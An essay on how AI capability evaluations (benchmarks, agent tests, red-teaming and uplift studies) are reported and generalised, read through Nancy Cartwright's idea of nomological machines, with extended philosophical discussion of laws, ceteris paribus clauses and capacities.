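# Capability evaluations as nomological machines: what AI test results belong to, and when they carry over to deployment

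## How AI capabilities are tested and reported

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most systems tested today are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and, with suitable software around them, work through long tasks on a computer. Developers test a model before releasing it, government institutes test it to judge how dangerous it might be, and buyers look at the scores when they choose a product. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that scores on fixed question sets inform decisions in areas including release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy, although they think such scores are a poor guide to how a system performs in real use.

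All of these uses rely on a test to predict something outside the test. Is a test result a fact about the model, about the whole set-up that produced it, or about a relation between the two? What must someone know about the test and the setting where the model will be used before the result supports a prediction there? The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has argued that regular behaviour appears only where parts are in a suitable, shielded arrangement, which she calls a "nomological machine". An AI test appears to be such an arrangement.

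### Four kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to answer short word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer scores only if it is identical to the stored one. Much of the appeal of benchmarks is that a computer can run them unattended. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

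An agent evaluation gives a model a goal, some tools and a computer environment, and tests how it acts over many steps, where an early mistake can spoil later steps. The result usually depends on the state of the environment at the end. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known agent tests, gives the model real bug reports from popular Python projects. A fix passes only if it makes the failing software tests succeed without breaking any that worked before.

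In a red-team exercise, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, describes it as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. Red-teamers search for failures rather than sample ordinary use, so the raw result is either an attack that worked or a search that found none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes these exercises because they tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

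Uplift studies supply that comparison. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without access to an AI system, then compare how well the two groups do. These studies therefore test a person with a model, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, class them as "impact evaluations" rather than capability evaluations. The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions.

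Two 2026 biology studies with novices, both on models from around mid-2025, show how much results can depend on study design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports both results in a comparison table. In the first study, 57 novices worked on computer-based tasks, and AI access made them about four times as accurate. The second, a preregistered trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory, found no significant gain on its primary measure and a modest benefit at intermediate stages. The participants, tasks and outcome measures all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. Someone who read only the first study would form a very different view of how much these models help novices than someone who read only the second.

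### The parts of a test set-up

All of these tests need more than a model. The table lists the parts of an agent evaluation, with a bug-fixing test as the running example. Simpler tests lack some of these parts (a multiple-choice benchmark may have no tools and hardly any environment).

| Part | What it is | In a bug-fixing test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model responds to input | One version of one model |
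| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the task | How to behave in the project and what to hand in |
| Scaffold | Software that lets the model take steps, use tools and keep track of the task | The loop that runs the model's commands and returns their output |
| Tools | The actions open to the model | Reading files, editing them, running code |
| Token and time budget | Limits on how much text the model may process or write (a token is a word or piece of a word) and on how long it may run | How much it may reason in writing before and between actions |
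| Task set | The problems | Bug reports from Python projects |
| Environment | Whatever the model acts on | A copy of the project's code |
| Grader | The program, model or person that decides what counts as success | The project's software tests |

Anthropic's engineers write that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. The task and the grader can also determine the result. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, when given a flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure. In another benchmark, some tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the grader checked only one location. Anthropic advises that when a strong model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

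Tools cause similar problems in much simpler tests. The GSM8K paper reports results for a model that was given a calculator, because the aim was to measure reasoning and arithmetic was seen as a distraction. Bean and colleagues would prefer the benchmark itself to handle the arithmetic, since otherwise two laboratories can report different scores merely because one supplied a calculator.

### From raw runs to an expectation

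*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) quotes a published score of 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, at a high reasoning setting. To produce a score like this, the evaluator's software gives the model a bug report and a copy of the code. The model reads files, tries things and edits the code, and the software records all of it in a transcript. The grader then runs the tests. Only the resulting pass or fail counts toward the score, however long the transcript is. The score for one trial is the share of tasks passed, and the published 80.8% is the average over 25 trials.

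The average hides something a user would want to know. A score of 80.8% fits a model that always fixes about four-fifths of the bugs and never fixes the rest. It equally fits a model that fixes any given bug about four times in five. Anthropic describes two measures that pull these cases apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If every bug had the same success rate *p* and the attempts were independent, then

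$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k .$$

With *p* = 0.808 and three attempts, pass@3 is about 99% and pass^3 is about 53%. For the model that always fixes the same four-fifths, both stay at 80.8%. Such differences also occur in real data. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models' answers to repeated questions were noticeably more consistent on one set than on the other.

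Next someone writes the sentence "Claude Opus 4.6 can fix software bugs". The scaffold, the budget, the Python projects and the grader have all dropped out, and only the model is left as the subject. A software firm reads the sentence and expects the model to fix the bugs in its own product. By this point there are three claims in play:

- It succeeded in this test.
- It can do this in general.
- It will do this for us.

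"It succeeded in this test" reports something that happened, and a sceptic can check it against the transcripts and the grader. "It can do this in general" covers an open-ended range of bugs that nobody has tried, usually without specifying the set-up, and the meaning of "can" here is disputed. "It will do this for us" is a prediction of what will happen, not just what could, in one place with its own code, instructions and reviewers. A firm could support that prediction without any view on general ability, by trying the model on a sample of its own old bugs. It could also have good evidence of general ability and still be disappointed, for example because its security rules forbid the model to run code.

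Generalizing even slightly beyond a test makes the result less certain. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error margins because the questions are only a sample. NIST found that two models may differ clearly on the benchmark even when the data don't show which is better on the wider population. Generalized accuracy also doesn't cover performance with a different scaffold or grader.

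A model may also reach correct answers by a method that would fail elsewhere. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models were given visual puzzles encoded as text and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the models answered correctly, they stated the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A stated rule is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but the gap is a reason to doubt that correct answers on these puzzles always reflect the ability the designers meant to test.

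### How common the step to general claims is

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, accuses AI companies of testing models on narrow tasks and then claiming "reasoning" or "understanding". One of its examples is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that is often used as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. The brief recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Two large reviews of published research give a better idea of how common the mismatch is than a few examples can.

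Bean and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks themselves for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the rest, kept 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

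About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. So about two in five papers gave a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

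These percentages rest partly on judgement. For the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But the shortfall in statistical testing is too large for coding disagreements to explain, and the trouble with definitions directly affects any claim that "the model can do X", because X is the contested concept. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, and have reservations only when the interpretation extends to "logical reasoning".

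Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research catalogue for work from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 papers, many of them in medicine, that evaluate named language models on applied tasks. A language model coded the papers, and the researchers corrected its output against a sample that two people had labelled by hand. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" as a class when the studies tested particular models. This share depends on whose labels serve as the standard (50.2% with one coder's, 58.6% with the other's), so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The odds of such a conclusion rise by about 23% with each year of publication.

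Readers often can't trace such a conclusion back to the test. Among the papers whose full text was available, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Where the model had an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on, and where the model could use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether it had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied.

The models tested also tend to be old. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For scale, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45 figure is uncertain because most papers give no test date, so the researchers assumed one, normally 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that do state a date, the median gap is 3.52 points. The median gap stayed above zero under every assumption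 the researchers tried.

Overgeneralizing can therefore make AI look weaker than it is, as well as stronger. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning or tools, and reports in its abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but their data did not show this. They also did not rerun any study on a stronger model, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change. Their one worked illustration lowers the 80.8% score to 9.9% by downgrading the set-up in nine steps. Only three of the steps are based on direct measurements, and each of those also changes the model, so the illustration is weak evidence.

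In their view, a capability claim that leaves out the settings is "really just a claim about a testing configuration", and they propose a 13-item reporting checklist. Full reporting would let a reader repeat the test, but it would not show which settings the result depends on. A hospital or a software firm that changes several settings at once needs to know this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers also name the population, task, organisation and AI implementation for which they expect a finding to hold, and say what further evidence would extend it.

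## Nomological machines: why regularities need an arrangement

Philosophers of science have long argued over a general version of the problem with test settings, which is what a regularity depends on and where else it will hold. Many twentieth-century empiricists took laws of nature as basic and explained other things by them. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, the third chapter of *The Dappled World*, Cartwright (1999) reverses this order by taking capacities as basic. A capacity is roughly what a thing contributes by having some feature. In her account, laws come from nomological machines.

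She uses "law" as her opponents usually do, to mean a necessary regular association between properties that empiricists accept, such as measurable ones. The association can be exceptionless or probabilistic.

### The definition, part by part

A nomological machine (the adjective comes from the Greek word for law) is "a fixed (enough) arrangement of components, or factors, with stable (enough) capacities". When run repeatedly in a stable enough environment, it produces the kind of regular behaviour that scientists state as a law.

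A drinks machine, one of the examples in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (Pemberton and Cartwright 2014), illustrates the parts of the definition. Someone inserts a pound coin, and shortly afterwards a can arrives in the bin. The components are the cans, the coin mechanism and whatever moves the cans. Their arrangement matters because the same parts in a heap would deliver nothing. Cartwright makes the same point with resistors and capacitors in a paper bag, which won't conduct a current. Each part also needs a stable capacity, so that it contributes the same thing from one day to the next.

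The environment must also be suitable, and nothing in it may interfere. Cartwright calls keeping interference out "shielding", and she thinks even very basic principles need it. For example, Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, relates the force on a body to its acceleration, but adding up all the known forces on an object won't reliably predict its acceleration if a strong wind is blowing.

The definition requires repeated operation because a single can dropping into a bin is an event, not yet a regularity. The repetition can be spread across several machines, though. A seed germinates at most once, but many seeds of the same kind go through the same process.

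Cartwright's definition covers rough regularities as well as exact ones. She counts her old bicycle as a machine that gives regular behaviour, even though nobody could describe that behaviour with any precision. How fixed or stable is "enough" depends on how exact a regularity someone wants.

### Kepler, Newton and Neptune

Johannes Kepler noted that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton worked out what would make a planet do that. His own proofs were geometrical, but Cartwright sketches the modern version, which is short. Let *r* be the distance from the sun to the planet, *φ* the planet's angle around the sun, *m* its mass and *l* its angular momentum. If we eliminate time from Newton's second law, the force along the line to the sun is

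$$F = -\frac{l^2}{m r^2}\left(\frac{d^2(1/r)}{d\varphi^2} + \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

The equation of an ellipse with the sun at a focus is

$$\frac{1}{r} = c\,(1 + e\cos\varphi),$$

where *e* measures how elongated the ellipse is and *c* is a constant. Differentiating 1/*r* twice gives −*ce* cos *φ*. When we add 1/*r*, the cosines cancel and the bracket comes to *c*. So

$$F = -\frac{l^2 c}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{r^2} = -\frac{GmM}{r^2},$$

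where *M* is the sun's mass and *G* the gravitational constant. A planet on such an ellipse must feel a pull towards the sun that falls off with the square of the distance. Newton also proved the converse, that a pull of this kind can produce the ellipse.

The *F* in the first equation is the total force on the planet. The sun's gravity supplies all of it only if nothing else pulls or pushes on the planet, which is the shielding condition. The components are the sun and the planet, which the model treats as points with mass, a distance *r* apart. Their relevant capacity is to attract each other. Nothing can block gravity, so the shielding is the absence of any other body massive enough and near enough to matter.

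In the real solar system, the planets also pull on one another, so their orbits typically deviate from perfect ellipses. Cartwright treats the system with the extra planets as a different machine, with more parts and different shielding conditions. Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit, also assumes that the planet's mass is negligible beside the sun's, so it is only approximately true for Jupiter and Saturn.

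Uranus didn't follow the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's principles. They suspected an unknown body, and found Neptune. The physicist Richard Feynman told this story to illustrate how a law that we trust can lead us to new phenomena. Cartwright thinks it shows that the astronomers had misdescribed the circumstances. They had wrongly assumed that nothing else was pulling on the planet appreciably, and she reads the discovery of Neptune as a correction to the shielding conditions.

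This is a fair description of what went wrong, but it doesn't favour her view over Feynman's. On both readings the astronomers kept the principle of gravitation and changed the list of bodies. They also needed some reason to expect that an unseen mass would attract Uranus. Cartwright concedes in a footnote that the usual reason is that all masses attract one another, although she thinks a weaker assumption would have been enough. The case does show that a prediction based on a sound principle can fail because someone wrongly assumed that nothing was disturbing the set-up.

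### The argument for a dappled world

Cartwright's general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Behind every regularity that we find highly reliable and think we understand, there is a nomological machine.
2. The regularity holds only while the machine runs properly.
3. Such machines are rare.
4. So regularities are few and local.

Cartwright offers the first premise as a prediction about any case the reader chooses, and supports it with examples from physics and economics. In her *Introduction* to a later symposium on the book, she is a little more cautious, saying that "almost all" the examples she has examined fit the pattern. She bases the second premise on the need for shielding and allows for degrees, since a poorly shielded machine yields "shaky regularities". She supports the third with a general impression that the right conditions seldom occur unless people engineer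 them.

"Dappled" is her word for a world with patches of order and much irregularity between them. She goes further in the *Introduction* and says that some situations may fall under no law at all.

### What "other things being equal" must refer to

If regularities depend on machines, a statement of a law needs a condition attached. Philosophers write this condition as *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal", as in "ceteris paribus, aspirin cures headaches". But it is unclear from the phrase which other things must be equal, and to what.

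Pemberton and Cartwright answer part of this question. They say the clause must refer to the successful operation of a machine that can produce the regularity, though they don't claim that this is sufficient. For aspirin, successful operation means that a person with a headache and the right physiology swallows the drug, and that salicylic acid passes through the stomach wall into the blood and on to the brain. The clause must also rule out disturbances large enough to spoil the regularity.

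An astronomer can handle a known disturbance in two ways. One is to add the other planets, and perhaps some comets, to the description of the machine. This improves the predictions, but the model becomes more complicated and fits fewer systems. The other is to keep the simple model of one planet and one sun, and exclude other bodies in the clause.

Once the machine is known, it also becomes easier to say why its results vary. Pemberton and Cartwright name four sources of variation, which the drinks machine illustrates:

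| Source of variation | In the drinks machine |
| --- | --- |
| Parts | Some coins are more worn than others |
| Layout | The cans sit in slightly different positions |
| Trigger | Customers push the coin in differently |
| Outside disturbance | Something jams the moving parts |

A regularity can survive a good deal of disturbance. A machine that throws cricket balls for catching practice works in wind, rain and swarms of insects, though very occasionally a ball hits a pigeon. Players can still rely on it because the disturbances are nearly always small and catching practice doesn't require every ball to land on the same spot.

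The ancient Romans knew that malaria is more common near swamps, and they blamed the air. The association was real, but it gave them little idea of what to do. The machine turned out to be an infected mosquito biting a person, and the swamp matters because mosquitoes breed there. So spraying a swamp helps only if the spray kills mosquitoes or otherwise disrupts the process, and a bed net can help without changing the swamp. Pemberton and Cartwright draw the same lesson for experiments. A good trial can establish that a policy worked without showing where else it will work, as policymakers found when a nutrition programme that had succeeded in Tamil Nadu failed in Bangladesh.

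### Is everything a machine?

Cartwright and Pemberton use the word "machine" very broadly, for the solar system, a battery, a firing neuron and a family that decides what its children eat. Cartwright even counts a lever, because she allows a whole situation to be "one simple machine" whose shielding is too obvious for anyone to notice. If the word covers all of these, the claim that every regularity comes from a machine may mean only that every regularity comes from whatever produces it.

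Cartwright also answers some apparent counterexamples by denying that they are regularities in the relevant sense. "Masses attract each other" seems to hold without any special arrangement, but she classes it as a claim about a capacity because it doesn't settle how anything will move. Depending on the circumstances, a mass may approach another, stay still or move away. She may be right about gravity, but a critic who proposes a counterexample can now expect to hear either that it does have a machine or that it was never a regularity, so it's hard to see what would count against the first premise.

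Using the word "machine" so broadly also creates a problem, because the argument depends on machines being rare, and they are everywhere if seeds, neurons and families count. Cartwright needs a wide definition to protect her first premise and a narrow one to protect her third, and she can't easily have both. This choice doesn't affect her conclusion that regularities are *local*, which needs only the first two premises, but it does affect her conclusion that they are *few*. There is little evidence that they are few.

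Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, attacks the first premise more directly. He argues that every mechanism, meaning an organised system of parts, must depend on stable regularities, while a stable regularity need not depend on a mechanism. The argument bears on nomological machines because Pemberton and Cartwright let readers of their paper substitute mechanisms for them. Cartwright could answer that a machine's parts need stable capacities rather than regularities, but this works only if capacities are more than renamed regularities, which is one of the points in dispute.

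The charge of triviality is much weaker against descriptions of particular machines. The claim that malaria comes from some machine or other is nearly empty, but the claim that it comes from the bites of infected mosquitoes implies that nets will reduce the disease and that a spray harmless to mosquitoes won't. That description would be wrong if malaria carried on unchanged when nobody was being bitten. Cartwright herself calls the nomological machine "only a philosophical concept", a way of sorting and understanding what happens. On this reading, investigators can use the concept to decide what to look for, and the interesting claims are about what they then find.

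### The case for universal laws

Cartwright's main opponents are philosophers she calls fundamentalists, who think that some laws hold everywhere, with no arrangement required. In *For Fundamentalism*, Hoefer accepts the name and defends the view that true mathematical laws describe the behaviour of all physical things at all times and places.

Hoefer's best example is the hydrogen atom, made of one proton and one electron. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for this atom. The solution yields a stable atom, and the differences between its energy levels match the energies of the light that hydrogen emits. Someone who knew only that opposite charges have the capacity to attract would expect the electron to crash into the proton. Adding that protons and electrons also have a capacity to form atoms would not explain why they do, and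 to say anything more we have to go back to the equation.

This is a good objection to the idea that capacities are more basic than laws. It is a weaker objection to the idea that regular behaviour depends on an arrangement, because the atom in the textbook solution is a very simple arrangement of two particles with nothing else acting on them. Cartwright makes a similar point in a reply printed after Hoefer's chapter. Hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences. To apply the equation to any of them, a physicist must represent those influences in the Hamiltonian, the part of the equation that describes the energies in the system. She doubts that this is always possible.

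Cartwright and Hoefer disagree partly about how far to generalize from success. Cartwright uses an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, a banknote fluttering down in a public square. Physicists have no good model of what the wind does to the note, so she sees no adequate reason to believe that *F* = *ma* holds for it. Hoefer finds this far too strict, because it comes close to believing a law only where someone has already shown that it holds, which is hardly generalizing. The note consists of the same kinds of particles as laboratory equipment, so he thinks the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern both. He also argues that if we had to model a car engine before believing that quantum mechanics applies inside it, we would have to reduce most of science to physics before believing in any universal law.

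Cartwright replies that theories apply more widely than Hoefer suggests, though far from everywhere. In her view, a theory holds wherever its concepts can correctly describe all the features that matter, inside or outside a laboratory. Neither of them can settle by observing banknotes whether those concepts can describe everything that affects a banknote.

Lipton, in *The Reach of the Law*, explains why the wider record of science doesn't settle it either. If some regions of the world are lawless, scientists might have built more successful models had those regions been lawful, but the regions might also have been lawful and too complicated to model. If laws are universal, scientists might have had just as many successes in a world with some lawless regions, because the regions they have modelled might have been orderly anyway. Since Lipton can't tell whether the evidence would have differed,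 he concludes that it is weak in both directions. Cartwright, in *Reply*, says her own assessment is essentially the same, and admits that she sometimes overstates the case for a dappled world.

Cartwright needs to take another of Lipton's objections more seriously. Shielding is never complete, since even the best laboratory has some dust, friction and gravity. If laws failed whenever several forces acted at once, there would be no laws in laboratories either. The word "enough" in her definition lets her reply that a slightly disturbed machine can still be regular enough for some purpose. But this reply replaces her picture of orderly patches separated by lawless gaps with one in which reliability declines gradually as disturbances grow.

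The fundamentalists don't all defend the same laws. Hoefer thinks that quantum mechanics and general relativity are both false in detail, and has faith only in the laws that will one day replace them. If today's theories were the best physics could ever offer, Hoefer would concede that Cartwright's view is more accurate. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar makes the bolder claim that current quantum theories are already close to the truth in every domain. As Hoefer notes, this exposes Sklar to objections that don't apply to a future, perfect physics. But nobody can check Hoefer's version against any law that physicists now have.

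### Are such laws empty?

Another group of critics thinks that physics has strict laws and that "ceteris paribus laws" don't exist. Earman and Roberts (1999) argued that philosophers had misconceived the whole problem. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue from testing. Take the claim "ceteris paribus, all Fs are Gs", and suppose we find an F. Nothing follows about whether it is a G, because other things might not be equal, and the claim gives no probability that they are. To get a prediction, we have to add that nothing is interfering in this case. If we can state this condition in a checkable form, we should write it into the law, which then becomes strict. If we can't, the prediction rests on an assumption that nobody can test.

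They argue that it doesn't help to explain away the exceptions one at a time. Many white substances are safe to eat, for example, and for each one that isn't, a chemist can presumably give a good independent explanation of why it is harmful. But nobody would conclude that white substances are, ceteris paribus, safe to eat.

Earman and colleagues think that the open-ended clause in physics is usually laziness. The philosopher Marc Lange had suggested that the law of thermal expansion, by which a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, needs an endless list of conditions, such as that nobody is hammering on one end and that the bar isn't inside a rigid case. They replace the list with one condition, that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary. For Kepler's ellipse, the condition is that no force acts except the gravity between the two bodies. They add that physicists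 derive the ellipse by applying strict laws to a system they assume contains only two bodies, and that the ellipse is not itself a law.

This is nearly the condition that Cartwright calls shielding. She and her critics agree about what has to be true for a planet to trace an ellipse, but disagree about whether the result should be called a "law" and whether the principles behind it are strict. The disagreement may be smaller still, because Earman and colleagues report that Cartwright accepts strict laws of a sort, in the form "systems of this kind have this capacity". Her reply in the same journal issue is titled *In favour of laws that are not ceteris paribus after all* (2002).

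Outside physics the objection is harder to answer, because there is often no short phrase that covers every possible disturbance. Pemberton and Cartwright's proposal helps in part, because a clause that names the machine has some testable content. A doctor can check whether the patient swallowed the aspirin and whether the acid reached the blood. But the clause "and nothing else interfered" remains open-ended, and Pemberton and Cartwright don't claim to have solved that problem.

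Earman and colleagues suggest that an oncologist who says smoking causes cancer, ceteris paribus, may be giving a short, imprecise summary of many precise findings. These include findings that smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers and that certain compounds in smoke turn normal cells cancerous at a higher rate. Each finding is testable, and the summary is only as good as the findings behind it. This seems right, and it fits well with the advice to identify the machine. On both views, someone who hears "other things being equal", whether about a drug or about what an AI model can do, should ask for the conditions.

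### If the fundamental laws are universal

If Hoefer is right that a few mathematical laws hold everywhere, Cartwright would have to give up the claim that some events fall under no law, and probably also that capacities are more basic than laws. The rest of her account would survive, and it matters most to someone who has a result from one set-up and must make a decision about another.

Lipton explains why with an imaginary black box. A green light on the box comes on, and then a blue one. It would be rash to conclude that blue will always follow green, on this box or any other, because many different inner configurations could produce a green light, and only some of them lead to a blue one. Even if all the wiring obeys strict physical laws, that doesn't make "blue follows green" reliable. Lipton thinks exceptionless regularities among observable properties are uncommon for this reason,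 and that most philosophers already accept this.

A fundamentalist can therefore agree with Cartwright that the regularities people use are local, and can take her practical advice to build well-shielded set-ups where control matters and rely elsewhere on the methods of sciences other than physics. Hoefer recommends Cartwright's philosophy of science to engineers and experimenters "wholeheartedly". Lipton cautions that people have to build and maintain a shielded set-up in an unshielded world, and that the gain in control may not be worth the effort.

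## Capacities: what a component carries between arrangements

Cartwright thinks that regularities hold only in the arrangements that produce them, but that some of what we learn in one arrangement is still useful in the next. Engineers build new machines from familiar parts, which they could hardly do if all they knew about a part was how the last machine behaved. In her view, they know the part's capacities. A magnet moved from a loudspeaker to a motor no longer helps produce sound, but it still attracts iron.

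In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, Nancy Cartwright was asked why capacities should apply across many situations if laws don't. The answer depends largely on her distinction between having a capacity and behaving in a particular way.

### Ryle's grocer

A fragile glass breaks when struck. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, and they usually tie each disposition to one kind of behaviour and so to one regularity. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Cartwright uses an example from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to explain how capacities differ. A baker can be baking right now, but a grocer can't be "grocing", only doing something more specific, such as selling sugar, weighing tea or wrapping butter. Ryle called dispositions like the grocer's "highly generic", and Cartwright says that capacities are dispositions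 of this kind, which can show themselves in an endless variety of ways.

Verbs such as "attract" make this easy to miss because they have two senses. In one sense, a body attracts another only if the other moves towards it. In the other, a body attracts another if it exerts a pull, even if the other doesn't move towards it. Newton's principle that masses attract each other is often false in the first sense, but Cartwright thinks it is true in the second, at least as widely as anyone has looked.

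In the paper *Causal powers*, Cartwright distinguishes a power (her later word for a capacity), the contribution it makes when exercised, and the overall result. Suppose a magnet lifts a pin off a table. The earth has the power to attract the pin, and its contribution is a downward pull, which continues while the pin rises. The overall result is that the pin rises. Removing the magnet would change the result but not the earth's contribution.

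### Same capacity, different behaviour

Electrons repel each other, so we might expect any two of them to move apart. Towfic Shomar, who worked with Cartwright on a research project about models, designed a set-up meant to bring them closer together. Two electrons start at rest inside a cylinder, a distance *r* apart. Each repels the other with a force

$$F = \frac{e^2}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r^2},$$

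where *e* is the size of the electron's charge and *ε*₀ is a constant. This is Coulomb's law. One electron can't get out of the cylinder. The repulsion drives the other through the open end into a magnetic field, which bends its path into a circle and steers it into an insulated chamber attached to the cylinder. With the right dimensions, the electrons are supposed to finish less than *r* apart.

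This description is incomplete, because a steady magnetic field can change an electron's direction but can't give it energy, and two electrons that start at rest in empty space don't have enough energy to end up closer together. The insulation would have to offset some of the repulsion, or something else would have to push the electrons together. The example still works with that addition, since a strong enough outside force can do this. Throughout, the electrons' repulsion depends on distance in the same way. But their motion also depends on the walls, the field and anything else acting on them, so Coulomb's law alone isn't enough to predict it.

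Cartwright's other example is a tax. A tax on a good normally raises its price, but the economist Francis Edgeworth noticed that it can also lower it. Hotelling (1932), in *Edgeworth's Taxation Paradox and the Nature of Demand and Supply Functions*, produced a model of a competitive economy in which this happens. In a version with two goods, a tax of *t* per unit on the first good changes the prices that buyers pay by

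$$dp_1 = \frac{tA}{D}, \qquad dp_2 = \frac{tB}{D}.$$

*D* is positive, but *A* and *B* depend on how the goods interact in production and consumption, and either can be negative. Suppose making more of one good raises the cost of making the other, and buyers treat the two as substitutes. The tax leads firms to make less of the first good, so the second becomes cheaper to make and its price falls. Buyers switch to the second good, and the drop in demand for the first can lower its price by more than the tax raised it. With only one good in the model, the tax always raises the price.

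In every version, the tax opens a gap of exactly *t* between what buyers pay and what sellers keep, but prices can rise, fall or stay the same. Cartwright calls *A*/*D* the strength of the tax's capacity to affect the price, but *A*/*D* varies between economies and can change sign, so the gap is a better candidate for what a tax carries from one economy to another.

### Three marks of a capacity in exact science

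Cartwright also gives everyday examples of capacities, such as her own irritability and her husband's inaccuracy. These are highly generic too, since irritability can show itself in many ways. But she thinks the capacities physicists work with have three further features that irritability lacks.

| Mark | Electric charge | Irritability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can identify it without relying on its displays | A particle's path in a magnetic field reveals its charge, even if it is not repelling anything | Family and colleagues know about it only from the outbursts |
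| It has a definite mathematical form and strength | Coulomb's law gives the force for any two charges at any distance | "Very irritable" is about as precise as anyone can be |
| There are known rules for combining it with other capacities | Forces add as vectors, and the total force divided by the mass gives the acceleration | Nobody can calculate the joint effect of irritability and a good night's sleep |

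Without the first mark, explanations tend to be circular. We say someone snapped because she is irritable, and we know she is irritable because she snaps. Cartwright isn't embarrassed by such circularity, even for gravity, but she agrees that a capacity is of little use if people can't tell it is present until it acts. She can tell which bulbs to plant to get daffodils, but not whether a dishwasher she is buying has the power to clean ordinary dinner dishes.

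Gravity has the second mark as clearly as charge does. Cartwright (2007), in *What makes a capacity a disposition?*, takes Newton's inverse-square formula to give the strength of one body's capacity to move another towards itself.

The rules in the third row differ from one science to another. An engineer finds the current in a complicated circuit by replacing the circuit on paper with a simpler equivalent and then applying Ohm's law. A price affects both how much sellers offer and how much buyers want, and an economist finds the outcome by requiring both relationships to hold at once. The two effects always operate together, so it is hard to estimate either one from sales data. Cartwright thinks scientists have to develop concepts and combination rules together, and that this is extremely difficult, although they have managed it in a number of areas. Whether anything like these marks applies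 to what people call an AI model's capabilities is a separate question.

### Do capacities add anything to the facts about behaviour?

Cartwright considers an objection that she adapts from the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Arthur Fine. Nobody can observe a capacity, so her reasons for ascribing one must come from how things have behaved. But then anyone with those reasons could make predictions directly from them, and talk of capacities would be a handy shorthand for information people already had.

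She replies in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* that there is no stock of facts about behaviour free of capacities. People experience pinches that hurt and aspirins that help. Even being red consists partly in the capacity to look a certain way in normal conditions. This seems right about experience, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because we can accept that "red" involves a capacity and still doubt that "aspirin can relieve headaches" adds anything to a record of who took aspirin and what happened next.

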